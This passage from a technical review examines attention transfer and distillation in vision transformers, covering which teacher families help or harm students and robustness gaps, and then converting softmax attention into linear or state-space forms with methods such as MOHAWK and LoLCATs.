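Copying closed 78% of the gap between training from scratch and fine-tuning, and distillation closed all of it. Transferring random attention from untrained teachers worked much worse than transferring none, so supplying attention from outside doesn't by itself explain the benefit. The student also needed the teacher's attention for each image. When Li and colleagues copied one average set of matrices for all images, accuracy fell to 79.7%.

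Several checks suggest that the student's performance did not come from relearning the teacher's features. By a standard measure of similarity, its internal vectors were no closer to those of a fine-tuned model than were the vectors of a model trained from scratch. Averaging the student's predictions with the fine-tuned model's raised accuracy to 86.3%, so the two must have made partly different mistakes. A student trained to match the teacher's residual stream instead of its attention reached only 81.3%.

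The teacher's attention depends on its features, so these results don't show that the features were unimportant. If a head in layer 15 separates a bird from the branch it sits on, its attention matrix reflects the work of the 14 layers below, and Attention Copy gives the student the result of that work. Attention Distillation is better evidence, because the trained student has to produce such matrices from its own features. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a student can do without the teacher's features if it learns to attend as the teacher does.

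### Where attention fell short of fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also tested the models on images unlike those in training. ImageNet-V2 has newly collected photographs, ImageNet-A has photographs that mislead standard classifiers, ImageNet-R has artworks, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch has drawings. For the iNaturalist datasets, which contain photographs of species, the models trained on iNaturalist images with a teacher pre-trained on ImageNet. The last column gives the share of fine-tuning's improvement over training from scratch that distillation recovered.

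| Test | From scratch | Attention Distillation | Fine-tuning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 88% |
| ImageNet-A | 32.0% | 54.3% | 56.5% | 91% |
| ImageNet-R | 51.9% | 56.8% | 59.6% | 64% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.0% | 42.9% | 45.2% | 68% |
| iNaturalist 2017 | 49.7% | 69.3% | 75.9% | 75% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 64.3% | 74.1% | 79.9% | 63% |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 66.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 78% |

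The distilled model scored about 2 points lower on average than the fine-tuned model on the four ImageNet variants. Both models scored 85.7% on ordinary ImageNet, so lower general accuracy can't explain the gap. Li and colleagues inferred that pre-trained features help with unfamiliar images even when they add nothing on familiar ones, but they didn't test this directly.

The teacher's training data also mattered. With a teacher pre-trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, fine-tuning still reached 85.2% on ImageNet, while Attention Copy reached 83.1%, almost the same as training from scratch. In three other cases, copying did slightly worse than training from scratch. With ViT-B, a smaller MAE model, for example, it scored 82.0% against 82.5%. Distillation beat training from scratch in all three, perhaps because the student could depart from the teacher's attention where it didn't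 suit the task.

### Teachers that made students worse

In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 model families and found larger failures. Seven families (DeiT, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE, iBOT, SigLIP2 and SAM) helped the student under both methods. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2) left it less accurate than a student trained from scratch. Copying the smallest DeiT model gave the largest gain, 13.9 points, and copying the base-size DINOv2 with registers gave the largest loss, 5.1 points.

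The table gives the accuracy of small student models trained with Attention Distillation. The students in the first two rows trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data), and the others trained for 100.

| Test | From scratch | DeiT teacher | DINO teacher | DINOv2 teacher | DINOv2 with registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 40.1% | 56.8% | 55.7% | 38.1% | 38.7% |
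| ImageNet-A | 9.2% | 17.6% | 17.2% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.9% | 69.5% | 69.9% | 61.4% | 61.6% |

Repeated runs of the small models differed by less than 0.2 points, so chance can't explain the pattern. The short training does exaggerate the successes, because good attention gives a student a head start that training from scratch can later make up. Distilling from the base-size MAE model gained 8.1 points in the new benchmark but only 0.9 in Li and colleagues' fully trained models. Copying from that model counts as a success in the benchmark, but in Li and colleagues' experiments it ended half a point below training from scratch. The DINOv2 failures persisted when Qin and colleagues extended training to 100 epochs, so short training doesn't explain them.

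### Locating the fault

Qin and colleagues then tested which part of the teacher harmed the students. They initialized some students with only the teacher's attention parameters and others with only its feed-forward parameters, set the rest randomly, and trained all the parameters. The table gives ImageNet accuracy.

| Parameters taken from the teacher | DeiT, small | DINOv2, small | CLIP, base |
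|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 65.3% | 70.3% |
| Attention | 71.7% | 63.7% | 69.4% |
| Feed-forward | 77.7% | 69.2% | 74.7% |

The useful parameters to transfer from DINOv2 and CLIP are therefore those in their feed-forward layers. Even with DeiT, the feed-forward parameters helped about twice as much as the attention parameters. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found pre-trained feed-forward parameters more useful than pre-trained attention parameters for initializing models with a kind of attention that takes less computation. This is consistent with the success of copying attention matrices, because the same query and key parameters produce different matrices when their input vectors differ.

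When transfer was tested at different depths, the poor result could not be traced to any single layer. The student performed worse than a model trained from scratch whether it used attention from the bottom or top layers of the small DINOv2 model, and regardless of how many layers it used.

Another test transferred only the queries, keys or values. Any one of them raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points when the teacher was DeiT, but lowered it when the teacher was DINOv2. With DINOv2 under Attention Copy, accuracy fell by 5.2 points for the queries, 5.7 for the keys and 15.9 for the values.

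Transferring the value vectors did the most harm, although they don't affect which patches their own layer attends to. This doesn't fit well with Qin and colleagues' conclusion from these tests that the fault lies in how the model routes information between patches. The tests suggest that the fault lies in the teacher's attention layers as a whole, more than in which patches they attend to.

### Restoring the missing parts

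The four failing families have parts that the standard student lacks. DINOv2, with or without registers, uses LayerScale, which multiplies each entry of a layer's output by a learned factor before adding it to the residual stream. CLIP normalises the patch vectors once more before the first layer. BEiTv2 uses LayerScale and a relative position bias, a learned number that raises or lowers an attention score according to the distance and direction between two patches.

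Qin and colleagues added these parts to the student without copying the teacher's values for them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from a student of the same design trained without a teacher.

| Teacher | Parts added to the student | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | None | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| DINOv2, small | LayerScale | +13.7 | +10.2 |
| BEiTv2, base | None | −4.5 | −1.7 |
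| BEiTv2, base | LayerScale | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| BEiTv2, base | Relative position bias | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| BEiTv2, base | Both | +17.9 | +10.2 |

The same change turned losses into gains for CLIP and for DINOv2 with registers. For DINOv2, LayerScale was enough without adding registers to the student.

The added parts alone lowered the accuracy of scratch training from 63.1% to 60.1% in the design that matches DINOv2, and by 2 to 3 points in the other designs. Adding the 13.7-point gain to 60.1% gives 73.8%, which is still 10.7 points above the standard student trained from scratch, so the lower baseline explains only part of the gain.

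This is strong evidence that the student's design determines whether it can benefit from the teacher's attention, but the reason is less clear. LayerScale doesn't let an attention layer compute anything new, although Qin and colleagues say the standard student sends the teacher's attention through a mismatched computation. If a head's output is (0.311, 0.090), as in the three-token example, and LayerScale multiplies the first number by 0.1, the output becomes (0.031, 0.090). A student without LayerScale could get the same result by shrinking the corresponding row of its output matrix W_O. Since the finished networks can represent the same things, the difference must come from how training proceeds, for instance from how strongly each layer affects the residual stream early on.

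Another useful control would be to give the student parts that its teacher lacks, such as adding LayerScale to a student of CLIP. If accuracy improved as much, that would suggest LayerScale makes any transferred attention easier to learn from, whether or not the designs match. The two BEiTv2 rows with a single added part are some evidence against this, because adding LayerScale alone didn't restore that student's accuracy.

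The BEiTv2 results suggest that Qin and colleagues copied the parameters that compute the attention, not the teacher's finished attention matrices as in the original Attention Copy. A relative position bias changes only attention scores, so adding it could make no difference if the student used the finished matrices. In the table, adding it changes the result from −2.1 to +17.9. Qin and colleagues also define the method as copying the parameters, although they write that the copied maps equal the teacher's. Their copying results are therefore not a direct repetition of the 2024 experiment. Their distillation results are, and they show the same split between families.

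### Matched layers that still did harm

Qin and colleagues measured how well the students had learned the teachers' attention, using the KL divergence between them in each layer. A standard student of the small DINOv2 model matched the first nine layers almost exactly, with a divergence below 0.01. In the last three layers, the divergence rose to between 1.3 and 2.7 nats. With the missing parts added, the divergence stayed low in every layer.

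Other experiments show that the student's inability to imitate those last three layers is not the whole reason it fails. A student that learned attention from only the first nine layers still ended 3.2 points below one trained from scratch. Multiplying the loss on the last three layers by ten made the result worse, with a drop of 8.6 points. Another student, which learned to reuse the teacher's ninth-layer attention in its last three layers, lost 5.4 points.

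The nine-layer student is the best evidence that matched attention can be harmful, not just hard to learn. It was trained to match attention that a standard student can match closely, and it would have done better without that target.

### Explanations that the experiments exclude

Qin and colleagues tried four ways of measuring the difference between attention matrices. With all four, increasing the weight of the attention loss helped students of DeiT and DINO and hurt students of DINOv2, so the choice of loss function doesn't explain the failures.

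No single feature of the teachers' pre-training separates the two groups either. CLIP learned by matching images to captions and failed, but SigLIP2 learned in the same general way and succeeded, as did FLIP in Li and colleagues' experiments. BEiTv2 failed and MAE succeeded, although both learned by predicting hidden parts of images. DINOv2 trained on data from outside ImageNet, but so did SAM. Attention sinks occur in both DINOv2 and DeiT. These counter-examples rule out each property as a sufficient cause, but a combination could still contribute. To settle the matter, researchers would have to pre-train two teachers that differ only in the suspected property, which Qin and colleagues leave to future work.

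For people who look at attention maps, the most important result is that a map that neatly outlines the object is a poor guide to whether another model can learn from it. Qin and colleagues used boxes drawn by people to measure how well each teacher's last-layer attention located the object in a photograph. DINO scored 79.9, DINOv2 69.8, CLIP 68.9 and DeiT 51.6, yet DeiT was among the best teachers. Adding the missing parts made both the DINOv2 and BEiTv2 students much more accurate, but it raised the DINOv2 student's localisation score from 76.1 to 83.7 and lowered the BEiTv2 student's from 68.2 to 51.6.

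### Attention and robustness

A student can also match its teacher's attention and classify ordinary images well, yet still do worse on unusual ones, as the 2024 results showed. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) investigated this gap at a much smaller scale, using ViT-S models, about a fourteenth the size of ViT-L, and 100 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000. All the students shared one MAE teacher of the same design, so the mismatch that affected DINOv2 didn't arise. Ponnock trained three models from scratch, three by fine-tuning and three by Attention Distillation.

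Distillation transferred the attention almost perfectly. On new images, the distilled students' attention diverged from the teacher's by an average of 0.017 nats, compared with 1.65 for fine-tuned models and 2.15 for models trained from scratch. The fine-tuned models diverged more than the distilled students even though they had started with the teacher's parameters.

Ponnock measured robustness as

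effective robustness = accuracy on unusual images / accuracy on ordinary images,

averaged over the four ImageNet variants. Training stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had hardly improved for 25 epochs. By then the fine-tuned models scored 0.49 to 0.50, the distilled students 0.44 to 0.48 and the models trained from scratch 0.42. Ponnock had registered in advance that a gap of 0.01 between fine-tuning and distillation would count as meaningful, and all three distilled students exceeded it. Later, Ponnock reran their training for the full 300 epochs.

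| Distilled student | Epoch at which training stopped | Accuracy when stopped | Accuracy after 300 epochs | Robustness gap when stopped | Robustness gap after 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 145 | 82.5% | 88.5% | 0.0575 | 0.0044 |
| B | 220 | 86.1% | 87.9% | 0.0323 | 0.0013 |
| C | 290 | 88.0% | 88.3% | 0.0181 | 0.0110 |

After full training, the robustness gap was below the threshold for two of the three students. Most of the gap had come from stopping training too early. Ponnock tracked the structure of attention by measuring how much different patches' attention overlapped. In the student studied most closely, this overlap had settled by epoch 24, long before robustness stopped rising. The fully trained students and the fine-tuned models had very different attention but similar average robustness, so in this comparison closeness to the teacher's attention made little difference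 to average robustness.

The agreement is only approximate, since the 95% intervals for all three final gaps extend above 0.01, up to 0.022 for student C. The gap also differs between the tests that make up the average. Fine-tuned models kept a lead of 2.5 to 3.8 points on ImageNet-A, while distilled students were slightly ahead on ImageNet-R. On images with artificial noise, blur and similar damage, the fully trained students scored 0.71, compared with 0.75 for a fine-tuned model and 0.72 for one trained from scratch. That comparison includes only one fine-tuned model and one scratch model, but it gives no sign that the gap has closed on these images.

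Ponnock also found that the claim about timing depends on how robustness is defined. A more common definition is how far a model's accuracy on unusual images exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. By this definition, students became less robust as they trained longer, and two of the three early-stopped students were more robust than their fine-tuned counterparts. Comparing models at equal ordinary accuracy avoids this dispute, and at about 88% accuracy the gaps were 0.004, −0.003 and 0.005.

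Stopping distillation too early may not explain the original gap in the larger models. Li and colleagues' distilled and fine-tuned models had equal accuracy on ordinary images but still differed by about 2 points on unusual ones. Repeating the experiment with more epochs would test Ponnock's prediction that longer distillation would shrink this difference.

### Changing the attention to test its effect

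To test whether attention affects robustness, Ponnock changed the attention during training with a loss from *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele, 2023). Guo and colleagues had noticed that many patches in a vision transformer attend to the same few others, and suspected that this makes the model fail when noise damages those few. Their loss sets very small attention weights to zero, then penalises the cosine similarity between each row of an attention matrix and the average row.

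This similarity, called redundancy, is different from how sharply a patch focuses its attention. If two rows are both (0.8, 0.2), each equals the average and the redundancy is 1. If they are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the average is (0.5, 0.5) and the redundancy falls to 0.86, although each row is as sharp as before.

Ponnock added the loss at four strengths. The strongest reduced redundancy by 0.025, about half the difference between the distilled and fine-tuned models, but hardly changed the sharpness or the match with the teacher. At equal accuracy, the average change in robustness stayed within 1 point at every strength and showed no trend.

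The test had little power to detect a moderate effect, because the uncertainty around each average was between 2.6 and 7.7 points. Ponnock's experiment could have missed gains of the size Guo and colleagues had reported from the same loss, which were 1.8 to 2.3 points on ImageNet-A and 1.1 to 1.5 on ImageNet-R, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. The loss also only reduced redundancy. Fine-tuned models are more robust than distilled ones and have more redundant attention, so the experiment made the students' attention less like that of fine-tuned models and can't show what would happen if it became more like it.

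Ponnock suggests that the students' features explain the missing robustness, as Li and colleagues had supposed, but infers this only by eliminating other causes. *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization* (2023) provides some indirect support. It reports that training heads to respond to different aspects of the input improved robustness, and that removing heads that relied on misleading features improved it further. The gains that Guo and colleagues found are also consistent with this account. Their models trained with the loss from the start, so the loss could have changed the features as well as the attention, and either change might explain the better robustness.

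## Converting softmax attention into cheaper forms

In the previous experiments, teacher and student both used softmax attention. Researchers also train students with a replacement for softmax attention, so that an expensively trained model can handle long texts with less compute. Such a student usually can't reproduce its teacher's attention matrices exactly. The main question is whether it has to approximate them or only match each attention layer's output.

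### Attention as a running total

The arithmetic of softmax attention grows with the square of the text's length because each exponential depends on a query and a key together, so the model can't summarise earlier tokens in advance. Linear attention replaces the exponential with φ(q)·φ(k), where the feature map φ turns each query or key into a list of numbers called features. The output for a query q is then

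Σⱼ (φ(q)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ / Σⱼ φ(q)·φ(kⱼ) = φ(q)ᵀS / φ(q)ᵀz,

where S = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ and z = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ). The query isn't part of either sum, so the model can add each token to S and z once and then discard its key and value.

A feature map with only two features comes close to the softmax in the three-token example. Let φ(q) be (2, 1).

| Token | φ(k) | φ(q)·φ(k) | Linear weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
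| First | (3, 1) | 7 | 0.636 | 0.665 |
| Second | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.273 | 0.245 |
| Third | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.091 | 0.090 |

With the value vectors from the first section, S has rows (1.3, 0) and (1.1, 1), and z is (4, 3). The query gives 2 × (1.3, 0) + (1.1, 1) = (3.7, 1). Dividing by 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 gives (0.336, 0.091), close to the softmax output of (0.311, 0.090).

With 128 features and value vectors of 128 entries, S and z together hold 16,512 numbers, however long the text is. Storing the keys and values of 8,192 tokens takes about 2.1 million numbers. But at most 128 feature vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so in a longer text the tokens overlap in S, and a query meant to retrieve one token's value also retrieves parts of others.

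State-space models such as Mamba-2 also keep a running total, but they multiply it by a learned factor before adding each token. If the factor is always 0.5, a token three steps back counts one eighth as much as it did at first. The resulting token-to-token weights form a mixing matrix, the counterpart of an attention matrix, but they can be negative and don't have to sum to one.

### Matching the weights

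Hedgehog, a method from 2024, trains feature maps to reproduce the teacher's attention weights. As Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LoLCATs*, describe it, the method multiplies each query or key x by a learned matrix W and sets

φ(x) = [softmax(xW), softmax(−xW)].

Hedgehog's loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and student's attention rows, as in Attention Distillation. The linear attention then replaces the softmax attention, and the model trains further on its task. The Hedgehog experiments mainly used BERT (110 million parameters) and GPT-2 (125 million), but also included Llama 2 7B, converted for one summarisation task.

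Zhang and colleagues tried Hedgehog's feature map in a general-purpose model, Llama 3 8B, with 40 million training tokens. The average score over six benchmarks fell from 72.0 to 55.7. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, the score fell from 66.6 to 24.2, no better than guessing. This feature map was therefore a poor substitute for softmax attention in a large model after so little training. The result isn't evidence against matching attention weights, because these students apparently learned from the attention layers' outputs instead.

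### Matching the matrix, then the outputs

In *Transformers to SSMs*, Bick, Li and colleagues (2024) converted Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters (the teacher), into Phi-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model with 1.5 billion (the student). Their method, MOHAWK, has three stages. The first minimises the distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each teacher layer's attention matrix and the mixing matrix of the corresponding student layer. The second minimises the distance between the two layers' outputs. The third copies the teacher's remaining parameters, including its feed-forward layers, into the student and trains the whole student to match the teacher's predictions.

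In the first two stages, each student layer receives the teacher's vectors as input, so the layers can train in parallel without passing on one another's errors. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), which describes the same three stages, notes that a state-space model's mixing matrix is usually implicit and that software builds it only when needed.

The stages used 80 million, 160 million and 2.76 billion tokens. Phi-Mamba averaged 62.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 64.9 for its teacher and 59.7 for a Mamba model trained from scratch on 315 billion tokens. Phi-Mamba also inherited its teacher's weakness on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage. It scored 50.1 and the teacher 53.4, compared with 64.9 for the Mamba model.

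The next table shows what each stage adds with the total fixed at 5 billion tokens. The second student keeps 4 of the 24 softmax attention layers. The third uses the teacher's design with newly trained attention layers.

| What the student matches | Phi-Mamba | Phi-Mamba with 4 softmax layers | Phi-1.5 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer outputs | 53.3 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| Predictions | 54.5 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
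| Layer outputs, then predictions | 62.3 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| Matrices, layer outputs, then predictions | 62.7 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

Training the students to match layer outputs before predictions added 2.8 to 7.8 points. Matching the matrices before both added only another 0.4 to 0.8 points. All three students improved with this extra step, but the gains are small enough to be partly noise. In Phi-Mamba, one benchmark rose by 2.5 points and another fell by 2.3.

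Bick and colleagues also tracked the matrices during the second stage. The student's matrices moved away from the teacher's and later came back, while the outputs kept improving. Even a short first stage improved the outputs in the second. The teacher's matrices therefore seem useful mainly as a starting point.

How closely a student's matrices can approximate attention may still matter. When Bick and colleagues trained students on layer outputs and predictions, the student with mixing matrices like those of linear attention scored 36.4 on average, and the one with Mamba-2's scored 59.2. In a separate test, Mamba-2's form also approximated Llama 2's attention matrices more closely, with a distance of 0.097 on Wikipedia text, compared with 0.132 for the linear attention form. That difference seems too small to explain all of the 23-point gap, so something else about training the two forms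 probably contributed.

### Matching only the outputs

In its standard form, LoLCATs trains the feature maps to minimise the mean squared difference between the linear and softmax attention outputs, rather than to match the attention matrix. FlashAttention can compute the softmax outputs, so training keeps the memory savings that a loss on the attention weights would lose. Zhang and colleagues report that this recovers the attention weights about as well as training on them directly.

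The second step trains the model to predict the next token, to correct the remaining errors. It uses LoRA, which keeps each large parameter matrix fixed and adds the product of two much smaller trainable matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a rank-8 update trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoLCATs also keeps softmax attention for roughly the last 64 tokens and uses linear attention only for earlier ones.

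The table gives MMLU scores for three sizes of Llama 3.1. Both students in each row have the same design and LoRA repair.

| Model | Teacher | Student without output matching | Student with output matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 66.1 | 51.4 | 54.9 |
| 70 billion | 78.8 | 28.7 | 67.7 |
| 405 billion | 83.0 | 33.9 | 72.2 |

Each LoLCATs conversion processed about 40 million tokens. Output matching added 39 points to the 70-billion-parameter student's score, which is the best evidence here that it can work without a loss on the attention weights. The 405-billion-parameter result is less clear because Zhang and colleagues added a cross-entropy loss on those weights for that model and don't report a run without it.

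On the other five benchmarks, the converted Llama 3 8B averaged 74.2, above its teacher's 73.1. This student was trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. A student trained on general web text scored 72.1, so the apparent improvement probably comes from the training data.

Much of the converted model's quality comes from the softmax window it retains. With Hedgehog's feature map, the converted Llama 3 8B averaged 55.3 over all six benchmarks with output matching but no window, 68.8 with the window but no output matching, and 70.7 with both. With another feature map, it averaged 39.5 with the window alone and 68.3 with both, so output matching can be essential too.

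In the LoRA step, updating only the value matrices gave an average of 74.2 on the five benchmarks other than MMLU, the same as updating the query, key, value and output matrices together. Updating only the queries gave 72.7, and updating only the keys gave 72.3. This suggests that, once the feature maps had been trained, adjusting what the heads copied helped more than adjusting which tokens they attended to.

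### Different weights with the same output

A loss on attention weights and a loss on outputs can rank two students differently. The table compares two possible students with the teacher from the three-token example. The teacher's attention weights are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and its output is (0.311, 0.090).

| Student's weights | Distance from teacher's weights | Student's output | Distance from teacher's output |
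|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.311, 0.090) | 0.67 | (0.311, 0.090) | 0 |
| (0.565, 0.345, 0.090) | 0.14 | (0.401, 0.090) | 0.09 |

The first student ignores the token that the teacher attends to most, yet its output is identical to the teacher's. A loss on attention weights would be lower for the second student. The first student's weights sum to 0.401, which is possible in a Mamba-2 model. Linear attention divides by the row total, so its weights always sum to one. Under that constraint, more tokens are needed before different weights can produce exactly the same output, as in Brunner and colleagues' proof.

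The first student matches the teacher only for these value vectors. If another text gave the first token the value vector (1, 0), the teacher's output would be (0.910, 0.090) and the student's would still be (0.311, 0.090). Training on the outputs of many varied texts therefore constrains the attention weights, which may be why LoLCATs recovered them without a loss on the weights themselves. The weights are poorly constrained for situations that are rare in the training data.

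In *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*, Qin and colleagues compared the two losses directly in small vision transformers. The students started with the teacher's attention parameters and learned to match either its attention weights or its attention outputs. The researchers tested each loss at five strengths on three datasets. For two kinds of linear attention whose weights are positive and sum to one, the best results with the two losses were about equal. For a third kind, InLine, matching weights did consistently worse than matching outputs.

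InLine's weights also sum to one, but some can be negative. For N tokens, each weight is

(score + 1 − average score) / N.

If the student computes attention weights by dividing each score by the sum of the scores, then scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.667, 0.333 and 0, but scores of 4, 1 and −2 give 1.333, 0.333 and −0.667. The teacher's softmax weights always lie between 0 and 1, so training the student to match them penalises weights outside that range, while training it to match only the teacher's outputs allows them.

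Two other students in the study, TTT and MHLA, never form an attention matrix. TTT fits small networks to the keys and values of each image, then applies them to the queries. MHLA summarises blocks of the image and mixes the summaries, with an added convolution. Both still produce an output at each position, so the output loss also works for them.

Matching attention outputs didn't transfer everything the teacher had learned. On ImageNet, a linear student of the larger, base size scored 76.5% when trained from scratch and 79.4% with output matching. Copying the teacher's feed-forward parameters gave 80.2%, and combining the two methods gave 81.4%. Copying all the teacher's parameters and matching outputs gave 82.0%. The softmax model scored 81.8%, but the difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

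This comparison supports output matching as the more general choice, but covers only image classification. Qin and colleagues note that RADLADS, a 2025 method for converting large language models, also matches attention outputs. They describe a 2026 method for object detectors that moves further from the attention matrix by matching only the features the converted network passes to the rest of the detector.

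### Loss of exact recall

Converted models lose the most performance when they have to find something specific in their input. LoLCATs lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score by 13.8 points but nearly preserved its average on the other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues suspect the MMLU drop is partly because each prompt contains five solved examples and the model must retrieve the letter of the right option from the text.

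Zhang and colleagues tested recall more directly by hiding a five-digit passkey in 8,192 tokens of filler. The original Llama 3 8B found it at least 92% of the time wherever it was placed, and a softmax version fine-tuned on Alpaca always found it. The LoLCATs version trained on the same data never did, but when it was trained on 10,000 passkey examples instead, it found every passkey.

The perfect score shows that the student's design can carry a number across thousands of tokens. But the filler repeats the same few sentences, and the training examples had the same form as the test, so the score is weak evidence that the student can recall an arbitrary detail from a real document. After ordinary training, the student failed completely. The Alpaca examples are mostly short, and joining them into long sequences does little to teach the student long-range attention.

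Retrieval is also hard for linear attention because it often requires nearly all of a head's weight to fall on one token, as in the retrieval heads described earlier. Zhang and colleagues found that their student models made larger output errors where the teacher's attention was more concentrated.

Choosing training texts in which the teacher attends further back raised the converted model's MMLU score from 55.2 to 56.5, but lowered its average on the other benchmarks from 72.1 to 70.9. Keeping some softmax layers worked much better. When Zhang and colleagues left the first 16 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers unchanged and converted the rest by output matching alone, MMLU reached 65.8, less than a point below the original. Bick and colleagues came within 1.2 points of Phi-1.5 on five benchmarks while keeping only 4 of its 24 softmax layers, though those benchmarks don't test recall from long texts.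 In both hybrids, compute in the remaining softmax layers still grows with the square of the input length.
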